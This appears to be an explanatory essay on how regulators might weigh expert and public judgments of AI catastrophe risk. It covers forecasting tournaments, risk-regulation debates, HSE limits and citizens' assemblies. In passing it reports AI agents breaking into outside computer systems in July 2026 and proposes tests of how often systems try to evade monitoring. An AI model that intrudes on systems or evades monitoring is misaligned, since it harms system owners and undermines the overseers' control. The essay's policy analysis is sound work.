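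Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI caused human extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence of which group forecast better. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or a 97 per cent chance of avoiding it. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding it. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1 (99.62 divided by 97).

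### Evidence that could come sooner

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent, so if he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1. The Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk. That would be a better test than the first test because it covers a longer period.

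Questions about actual harm would be more relevant than questions about capability. One example is LEAP's question about a limited disaster, meaning at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The experts' answers imply a chance of about 31 per cent by 2035. The public's figure is 35 per cent by 2050, which implies about 15 per cent by 2035 if the risk is spread evenly over the years. A disaster by 2035 would favour the experts' forecast by about 2 to 1, and no disaster would favour the public's by about 1.2 to 1. Neither result would settle which group is better at judging AI's dangers.

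Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms would provide evidence faster. Forecasters could predict how many times AI agents will break into outside computer systems next year, how much money criminals will steal with AI's help, or how many deaths official investigators will attribute to AI errors. Dozens of these questions, with clear rules for counting, could show within a few years whether any group is calibrated about harm. They would be most useful if forecasters also predicted how companies and governments would respond, because a catastrophe would probably require those responses to fail.

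The tournament's resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and other signs of progress rather than harm. The closest evidence on harm in Todd's review is about the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026, and Todd finds they were right. Many of the same people had badly underestimated AI's test scores, so their errors about capability did not carry over to their economic forecasts. But these forecasts covered a short period, while Pew's question about job losses covered the next 20 years.

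## Should a regulator follow expert or public judgments of risk?

Experts usually know more about how likely a harm is, while the public has a better claim to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Many writers on regulation accept some version of this division. It is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because specialists disagree enormously about the likelihood, and many of them work for the companies that a regulator would have to control. The debate also began when experts were usually less worried than the public, so some of its arguments would support the opposite policy if AI specialists are the more worried group.

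### The case for experts

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a judge who joined the US Supreme Court a year later, argued that public fear leads governments to spend money on the wrong dangers. Zubler's (1994) review of the book describes some of his examples. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million of cleanup meant that children could safely eat the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp and no children were eating the soil there. A federal rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each death it prevented, about 42,000 times as much as a rule on aircraft cabin fires, which cost about $100,000 per death prevented.

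Breyer blamed a vicious circle. People overestimate a small risk, and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Scientists cannot prove that low doses are harmless, so regulators rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. The public then trusts regulators less and demands even stricter laws. Breyer wanted a small group of career civil servants, experienced in several agencies and protected from political pressure, to set priorities for the whole government.

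At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already offered a defence in the book, arguing that voters and Congress could control one group with published criteria more easily than a mass of separate decisions. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, argues that most such reforms face a practical difficulty because they conflict with responsiveness to voters, the principle that matters most to elected officials when they design programmes.

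In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people misjudge risks because vivid examples come easily to mind, because they think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and because like-minded people push one another towards extremes. He wanted expert agencies to decide by cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected gains and costs. In the introduction, he accepted that a democracy should respond to public fear, but thought it should also deliberate and give reasons. If people feared a trivial risk, he thought the government should try to dispel the fear instead of paying to reduce the risk.

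Following expert judgments of risk can lead to stricter rules. Sunstein writes that people are sometimes "fearless when they should be frightened". Breyer cited a 1990 comparison by science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which the public worried about industrial pollution of rivers and hardly at all about radon, while the experts ranked radon high and river pollution low. An agency that followed the experts would have done more about radon than voters asked for.

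### The case for the public

Slovic argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that laypeople sometimes lack information, but their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' assessments leave out. He therefore advised regulators to exchange views with the public so that each side can learn from the other.

He also explained why a strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. People treated it as a signal that the operators might not understand their own reactors. A death count leaves out this information, which is relevant to the chance of a worse accident.

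The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette based her argument on consent. In *Risk* (1998), she distinguishes risks that people largely choose, such as eating fatty food, from those that others impose on them, such as a nearby gas facility. The difference matters even when the imposed risk is smaller. In an earlier book, Sunstein had called it irrational for people to demand action on industrial toxins but not on poor diet and lack of exercise. In her review of that book, Shrader-Frechette (2003, *Risk and Reason*) answered that people have a right to decide how much they exercise, but a polluter has no right to expose them to its waste.

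She also thinks people should receive compensation when a risk they could not avoid harms them. When *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) came out, American law limited the liability of nuclear operators to $7.2 billion per accident, while a Soviet economist put the cost of Chernobyl at $283–358 billion. Environmentalists argued that the industry would not need the limit if it really thought accidents were as unlikely as it claimed. This argument is weak, because a company may want protection from even a remote event that would bankrupt it. But someone could accept the industry's estimate of the probability and still object to bearing nearly all the losses from an accident.

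Shrader-Frechette also doubted the experts' probabilities. In one study, thirty experts estimated how likely each of sixty reactor components was to fail. On average, the highest estimate for a component was 167,820 times the lowest. This ratio compares only the two most extreme estimates, so most of the experts were probably much closer together. Dutch researchers later checked the Reactor Safety Study against operating records for seven kinds of subsystem failure. Each of the study's ranges should have had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, but all seven recorded values fell outside their ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the seven results independent, the chance of this would have been one in ten million.

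The sociologist Brian Wynne added that laypeople sometimes know relevant facts that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers from selling sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, because scientists had studied caesium mainly in clay soils, which bind it. In the peaty soil of the hills, grass kept absorbing the caesium, and some restrictions lasted for many years. Farmers warned that hill sheep would do poorly if scientists penned them for an experiment, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

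### Are lay judgments values or mistakes?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought Sunstein had misunderstood where public fears come from. *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of *Laws of Fear* by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, argued that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. For example, people who value equality are quicker to see industry as dangerous, and people who value individual freedom are quicker to see guns as safe. The reviewers called this cultural cognition. On this view, a government that dismisses public fears as errors also removes people's values from the law.

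Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, argued that experts may know more about the size of a risk but have no special competence to decide what kind of society the law should promote. He reported that the link between cultural outlook and attitudes to guns was about as strong in people who knew a lot about politics as in those who knew little. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the link.

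Kahan also saw a problem with his own position. Some people may want strict drug laws partly to mark drug users as deviant, and a liberal state is not supposed to take sides between ways of life. He suggested that the dry language of costs and benefits might be useful because it keeps such conflicts out of regulation, but said he was unsure.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a form of error. If people think guns are dangerous because everyone around them does, or because they dislike what guns stand for, their belief about how many deaths guns cause may be false. He argued that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that cultural outlooks also pervade experts' assessments, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's.

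More careful thinking may not remove the influence of culture. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016) traces the study *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* to this debate. In that experiment, people who were good with numbers divided more sharply along political lines than others did when interpreting data about gun control. This counts against Sunstein's hope that experts will agree because they reason more deliberately.

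Polling on AI gives some support to both Sunstein's and Kahan's accounts. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose among American liberals but not among conservatives. Liberals' basic values can hardly have changed that much in three years. People probably took new beliefs from news, politicians and one another, as Sunstein described. Kahan's account also fits if AI has recently become a symbol in a wider conflict over big business. In that case, though, a regulator should be wary of treating a poll from September 2026 as a lasting measure of what people value.

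### When specialists are more alarmed

If experts see more danger in AI than the public does, deferring to them would support stricter rules. Breyer's civil servants would have to treat AI like radon and spend more on it than voters asked for. In the summer of 2026, only 6 per cent of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Sunstein's argument would also support action, since his principle is to respond to serious risks whether or not people fear them.

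It makes little sense to accuse the public of panic where specialists give the higher estimate, as they did for an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths. Whether the accusation applies to extinction is less clear, because American voters gave higher estimates than AI researchers in 2023. But even for extinction, the government could not simply tell people that their fear was groundless, because the median researcher put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 per cent.

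A sceptic could instead accuse the experts of panic. Experts can also make the errors Sunstein listed, and a small profession whose members read one another's work and meet may be especially likely to move towards an extreme view. Shrader-Frechette cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that experts are as likely as laypeople to misjudge risks when they have no record of how often an event occurs. This finding, which she used against experts who were calm about a risk, applies equally to frightened experts.

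Other arguments for the public survive the change of direction:

- **Consent.** People can refuse to use a chatbot, but they cannot opt out of a catastrophe that affects everyone. If they believe the danger is much smaller than specialists do, any consent they give may also be poorly informed. A right of veto for every person would block almost any technology, however, so in practice consent has to come through elections and legislation. A national government also cannot consent on behalf of other countries.
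- **Compensation.** Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. For smaller disasters, liability is a real option, and two-thirds of the researchers surveyed by O’Donovan and colleagues thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the world.
- **Signals.** When AI agents broke into outside computers in July 2026, the direct harm was small compared with a catastrophe. The break-in still gave people a reason to think that developers had less control over their systems than they had assumed.
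- **Local knowledge.** Hospital staff and the operators of power grids know how people work around safeguards in practice. That knowledge could improve estimates of a limited disaster, but no profession has comparable experience of superintelligence.

Kahan's argument also still holds. It was mainly a defence of public fears, but it would protect public calm in the same way. If people dismiss the risk of AI because worrying about it seems hostile to business or progress, their calm expresses a value as much as fear of nuclear power does, but it gives a regulator no evidence about whether developers can control advanced AI. Anyone who wants the government to act on climate change despite public doubt already accepts that such values cannot settle a question of fact.

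### Facts from experts, values from the public

The usual compromise is for experts to estimate the risk and for the public, or its representatives, to decide whether to accept it. This works when both sides understand the estimate and disagree only about what to do. Suppose specialists agreed that an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. Engineers aren't trained to judge whether faster medical research would be worth that risk, and voters could decide without knowing how the system worked.

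The division also helps a regulator notice when researchers are offering values instead of knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers cared less than the British public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. Researchers were somewhat more likely to say that companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work (47 per cent of those in universities and 43 per cent of those in industry, compared with 37 per cent of the public). Researchers may know more about how explanations affect a system's accuracy or what training data contributes, but whether to require explanations or permission is partly a question of fairness, on which they have no special authority.

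The problem with the compromise is that someone has to decide what the experts should estimate. Shrader-Frechette divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating its size and judging whether it is acceptable, and argues that every stage involves value judgments. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 600 times their median for extinction by 2030. A regulator could use either estimate and truthfully claim to be following the experts.

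Computer science and forecasting cannot show which figure matters more. Which outcome to estimate depends on how much worse extinction is than an enormous loss of life, and on whether permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe if nobody dies. How far ahead to look depends partly on what people owe to future generations. If the public decides only after experts present their number, it has no part in the choices that did most to determine that number.

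A guide to risk controversies in a National Academies publication lists several other reasons that laypeople and experts conflict. They may be trying to solve different problems, disagree about what is feasible, or see the facts differently. Feasibility matters for AI because an estimate of danger often includes a guess about whether governments could slow development. That guess is about politics, and AI researchers are not the leading experts on politics.

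### When the experts cannot agree

The compromise also assumes that experts agree enough to give the regulator an answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned participants' median estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics' after eight weeks of discussion. If a safety rule is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 1 per cent, the concerned group's estimate would justify it but the sceptics' would not. The regulator then has to decide which group to believe, or how to act while the disagreement is unresolved.

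A regulator acting under uncertainty can mistakenly allow a dangerous technology or block a safe one. Shrader-Frechette called the first mistake a consumer risk and the second a producer risk, and argued that regulators should try harder to avoid the first. Her argument is strong for irreversible harm, since a government can later permit a technology it has blocked but cannot undo extinction. The labels fit AI less well, because blocking safe AI would harm patients who need new treatments as well as companies.

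She also preferred maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She wrote that many laypeople already ask for this when probabilities are uncertain. Maximin ignores probability, however. If extinction is possible only with advanced AI, a regulator following the rule must reject advanced AI even if the chance is one in a billion. But if extinction is possible even without it, for example because a less careful country might build it instead, the worst outcomes are the same and maximin gives the regulator no basis for choosing. Regulators therefore still need at least a rough estimate of likelihood.

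The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimates of existential risk from AI have no adequate basis in past events or in theory, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. It is fair to ask a government for reasons that meet this standard, and an expert's percentage alone does not. But a decision not to regulate also affects people who reasonably reject its premise, since those who think the danger is high have to live with it if the government acts on the belief that it is low.

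### Experts who work for the regulated companies

Shrader-Frechette complained that the industries responsible for a hazard often employed the experts who assessed it. AI has the same problem, although the direction of the bias is uncertain because company employees have incentives both to reassure people and to exaggerate the risk. The greater difficulty for a regulator is that only the companies have full knowledge of their unreleased systems, so they can influence a decision by choosing which evidence to provide, even if every employee is sincere.

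Breyer's plan would not solve this, because it protects civil servants from voters and politicians but leaves them dependent on companies for information and probably for recruits. In *Regulating Risks*, a review of Breyer's book, the economist Robert Pollak (1995) also questioned quantitative risk assessment, the supposedly scientific part of regulation. Insulating experts from politics is most useful when their methods are reliable, and there is no established method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

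Shrader-Frechette proposed that governments pay for alternative assessments, so that the public would not have to choose between accepting the industry's figures and funding its own assessments. She also wanted regulators to rank experts by the success of their past predictions. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but she answered the same objection about reactor meltdowns by proposing that experts be checked on the smaller failures that could combine to cause one. An AI regulator could ask company staff and independent specialists to predict, for example, how often a new system will try to evade monitoring, and give more weight to whichever group predicts more accurately. This would work only if outsiders could run the tests or inspect the results.

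O'Donovan and colleagues likewise advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Most AI researchers in their survey thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and the team warns that researchers' views may become harder to hear as more of the field moves into companies with reasons for secrecy.

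They recommend a dialogue between researchers and the public about AI's risks and opportunities that concentrates on harms that already worry people, such as disinformation and the misuse of personal data, instead of speculating about future ones. Since researchers and the British public largely agree about those harms, a regulator could act on them without choosing which group to follow. But this approach could leave out a catastrophe that many specialists consider possible but few people name as their greatest worry. By Sunstein's reasoning, lack of public concern is a poor reason to neglect a serious risk.

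A public dialogue could discuss catastrophe without asking citizens to estimate its probability. A randomly chosen group could hear from both alarmed and sceptical specialists, then say which outcomes a regulator should try hardest to prevent, how far ahead it should look, and whether it should worry more about acting too early or too late. Specialists would then estimate the probability of those outcomes by the dates the citizens had chosen.

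## How could a regulator combine expert estimates with public tolerance?

A regulator could take the probability of a catastrophe from experts, take the highest acceptable risk from the public or existing safety law, and compare the two. Most people who have made such a comparison conclude that AI is too risky. But the result depends heavily on which risk limit they use and, for some limits, on how they average the experts' answers.

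### Airline safety as the limit

Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 per cent of 933 Australians in a University of Queensland survey expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel compares this standard with forecasts of AI catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

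For aviation, Noetel uses a figure of about 150 deaths a year. The article does not show the calculation for AI, but the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament nearly reproduce both results. The superforecasters gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which includes a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them:

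- Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths
- Smaller catastrophe: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million = 14 million expected deaths
- Total: 44.4 million over 75 years, or about 592,000 a year
- Ratio to aviation: 592,000 ÷ 150 = about 3,900

The AI specialists' medians (12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction) give a ratio of about 28,000.

Expected deaths are an average over possible futures. In most of them AI causes no catastrophe, but in a few it kills hundreds of millions of people or everyone. About two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from extinction, so the ratio depends mainly on their 0.38 per cent estimate of its probability. Varying that estimate alone within its margin of error would give ratios from about 2,200 to 6,300.

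The comparison also assumes that people who want AI to be as safe as flying have catastrophe in mind, but some may have been thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car. Total deaths are also an odd measure of a safety standard. If people flew twice as much at the same risk per flight, aviation deaths would double and AI would look half as bad relative to flying.

### Limits from British safety law

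Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial hazards, expresses its limits as one person's yearly risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every safety measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Above the upper limit, operators must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen.

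These limits have some claim to reflect public opinion. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, wrote that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk" and recommended that HSE publish guidelines for the public, experts and Parliament to discuss. HSE later consulted on extending its approach beyond nuclear power, and most comments were favourable. However, people who reply to government consultations are rarely typical of the public.

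LEAP's forecasts can be converted to the same measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, under slow and rapid AI progress. If exactly a tenth die, each person's risk is a tenth of that probability. Dividing by 24 years gives a yearly figure:

| AI progress by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | One person's risk of death by 2050 | Risk per year | HSE's category |
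|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 24,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Rapid | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 4,800 | Intolerable |

A chance of catastrophe by 2050 above 2.4 per cent would exceed the limit. A regulator who assumes progress will be either rapid or slow, and gives rapid progress at least a 35 per cent chance, would put the overall risk above the limit. The death toll also matters, because this question counts any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If the average catastrophe killed about a quarter, the risk would reach the limit even with slow progress.

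The same method puts the superforecasters' 592,000 expected deaths a year at about 1 in 13,500 per person, just inside HSE's upper limit. The same forecast is therefore 4,000 times too high by the airline standard but tolerable, with precautions, by HSE's. The choice of limit matters far more than the choice between superforecasters and specialists, whose ratios differ by a factor of seven. The two limits are so far apart partly because HSE's is the highest risk it would tolerate for anyone, while the aviation figure is the risk airlines achieve.

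Spreading the risk evenly over 24 years is a simplification, though LEAP's forecasts for 2030 suggest that this makes little difference if AI progress is rapid. The yearly risk would then be about 1 in 4,500 until the end of 2030 and 1 in 5,000 for the next two decades. If progress is slow, it would rise from about 1 in 56,000 in the first period to 1 in 22,000 in the second. The risk could also be concentrated in a much shorter time, such as the year a company first runs a superintelligent system. If the whole 5 per cent risk fell in a single year, each person's risk that year would be 1 in 200. A yearly limit is therefore less suitable for an event that may happen once than for a chemical plant that runs for decades.

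### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people could die at once. A person's risk of death can be 1 in 24,000 a year because of scattered accidents that each kill a few people, or because of a single event that might kill 800 million. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE accepts that regulators must deal with both individual risk and wider social concerns. It therefore has a separate guideline for large accidents, under which the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people is intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

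LEAP's question about a limited disaster uses the same number of deaths as HSE's guideline. The experts' estimate of 62 per cent by 2050 is equivalent to about 1 in 26 a year, nearly 200 times the guideline. The public's 35 per cent is about 85 times the guideline, so AI exceeds it on either estimate. But HSE wrote the guideline for a single industrial site, and LEAP asked about AI worldwide. All the world's chemical plants together would probably exceed it too. LEAP's question also counts events that cause 100 billion dollars of damage, even if they kill nobody.

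The Delphi study led to a similar verdict. For 18 of its 24 risks, the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent, which many risk-governance frameworks would class as "intolerable", according to Saeri and colleagues. One of them, Neil Thompson, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and says that neither industry could carry risks at that level. (Noetel also worked on this study, so its verdict and the Australian one are not fully independent.)

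Their verdict makes sense if judged by the risk of mass death, but not by the risk to each individual. A 10 per cent chance of a million deaths within five years gives the average person a yearly risk of only 1 in 400,000, well below HSE's upper limit. But it also means a chance of about 1 in 50 each year of an event that kills 20,000 times as many people as the 50-death accident in HSE's guideline. The comparison is loose, because large financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe in the study. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

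Their results on safety measures may be more useful to a regulator. The experts thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and from competition between developers from 16.6 to 7 per cent. If the experts are right, HSE's approach would require these measures even for a risk in the middle category, because the measures are reasonably practicable. A regulator could then act without first settling whether the risk is intolerable. It would still have to decide what the measures are, because the study described them only briefly, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

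### Which expert estimate to use

A median can hide strong disagreement, so the result can depend on how a regulator combines the estimates. Suppose eleven experts give these chances of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 25 per cent. The regulator could use the median, the mean or a cautious percentile, such as the 90th, which is higher than about nine-tenths of the answers.

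| Method | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | One person's risk per year | HSE's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1 in 24,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Mean | 5% | 1 in 4,800 | Intolerable |
| 90th percentile | 15% | 1 in 1,600 | Intolerable |

Using the mean instead of the median has the same effect here as assuming rapid instead of slow AI progress. Real answers could easily be this skewed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean chance of extinction or disempowerment was about 3.2 times the median. If the same ratio held for LEAP's answers for slow progress, their mean would be 3.2 per cent, or about 1 in 7,400 a year for each person. HSE would class that risk as intolerable.

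The mean gives every answer equal weight, but a single expert could raise it by exaggerating. The median protects against that but ignores how worried the most worried experts are, and they may be the ones who have noticed something important.

A regulator who uses a high percentile of the expert estimates treats missing a real danger as worse than restricting a safe technology. That is defensible, but choosing the 90th percentile instead of the 75th is a value judgement, and the public has as much claim to make it as the experts do. The result also depends on who sits on the panel, since adding two very worried people to a panel of eleven could change the 90th percentile a great deal.

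A regulator should choose its method before seeing the estimates, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the verdict it wants. It could also publish the share of experts whose own estimate is above the limit, which is four out of eleven in this example. Ministers would learn more about the disagreement from that share than from any average.

### Asking people for their own limit

Another approach is to ask the same people how large the risk is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports an April to July 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners, mostly current or former American officials, military officers and technical experts. Forty per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, meaning one with at least 10 million deaths. Of those who gave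 both an estimate of the risk and a level they considered acceptable, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level.

This approach needs no limit borrowed from another industry, but the 61 per cent figure does not measure how large these people think the risk is. Someone who expects a 1 per cent risk and would accept only 0.5 per cent counts as over their limit, while someone who expects 8 per cent and would accept 10 per cent does not, even though they think catastrophe is far more likely.

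According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), respondents gave the level of risk they would accept for a particular benefit, the United States continuing to pursue leadership in AI. An American official may accept a good deal of risk to stay ahead of China, but people in other countries would face the same risk without that benefit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, supported the survey.

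The Australian survey shows how much promised benefits can change people's answers. Noetel reports that half of respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44 per cent of the sample both demanded airline-grade safety and accepted a risk far higher than any airline's. These people are not necessarily irrational, since they may expect ordinary AI products to be very safe but make an exception for enormous benefits. A regulator who used only the airline question would miss that exception.

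People also seem willing to wait. In the same survey, 80 per cent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. The question gave both probabilities, so the answers show what people would want if the experts were sure of the numbers.

Economic theory gives another reason why tolerance varies so much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses for society between ordinary growth and advanced AI that brings much faster growth but might kill everyone immediately. How much risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, faster growth can justify a considerable risk of extinction. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain has a ceiling,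 and the planner accepts almost no risk. Economists disagree about which assumption is more realistic, so a regulator cannot set a risk limit from the model alone.

A simple question about tolerance can produce very different results. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64 per cent of Australians said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), only 46 per cent did, even though the campaign wants stricter rules. Nearly everyone in the Lowy poll chose a side, so a neutral option in the campaign's poll could explain much of the gap.

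### What a citizens' assembly could decide

Polls record quick answers to questions most people have never considered, whereas a citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to hear evidence and discuss it. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires specialist knowledge and speed. Xiyue suggests that an assembly agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

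In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a four-day citizens' assembly on AI with 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Their 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In an accompanying survey of 734 residents, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 81 per cent were concerned about malicious uses of AI and 59 per cent about job losses. Only 10 per cent trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57 per cent for universities and research institutes.

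The assembly shows that ordinary people can agree on detailed proposals about AI in a few days. But a regulator cannot tell from principles such as human control whether a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high. The organisers would have to ask the group for a limit, probably in several ways. They could describe the same risk as a percentage, as odds and as expected deaths, with and without promised benefits, and see whether the group's answer stays the same. They would also need to balance the speakers, because one side's arguments can sway newcomers, as they did at the Harvard event on AI extinction.

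An assembly also needs someone who is obliged to respond to it. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a public exercise on AI risks, and OpenAI took part. CIP (2023) found that people wanted regulation and worried about relying too much on technology that nobody fully understands. OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended a discussion with six participants and considered the findings (Citizens Foundation, 2023), but it did not have to adopt any of them.

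### Who sets the limit now

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems largely decide how much risk from them is acceptable. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, makes this process more formal. Commitment 4, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, requires companies that sign the code to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model.

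Companies must set these criteria in advance, so they cannot relax them when a profitable model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this the critical safeguard, but notes that companies still choose the level themselves. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must also allow a safety margin for flaws in their tests and for people getting around their safeguards.

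The code's risk levels describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to kill someone. A company might decide, for example, not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Comparing that rule with HSE's limits would require estimates of how many people would try, how many would succeed and how many would die. To apply a public limit, a regulator would need specialists to make these estimates for each dangerous capability. It could then reject a company's criteria if they allowed too much risk.

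HSE sets the limits for a chemical plant, and the operator must show that the plant meets them. Under the code, an AI company sets its own limit and assesses its own model against it. Outside evaluators would solve only part of this problem. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, point out that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. They propose that an international citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.
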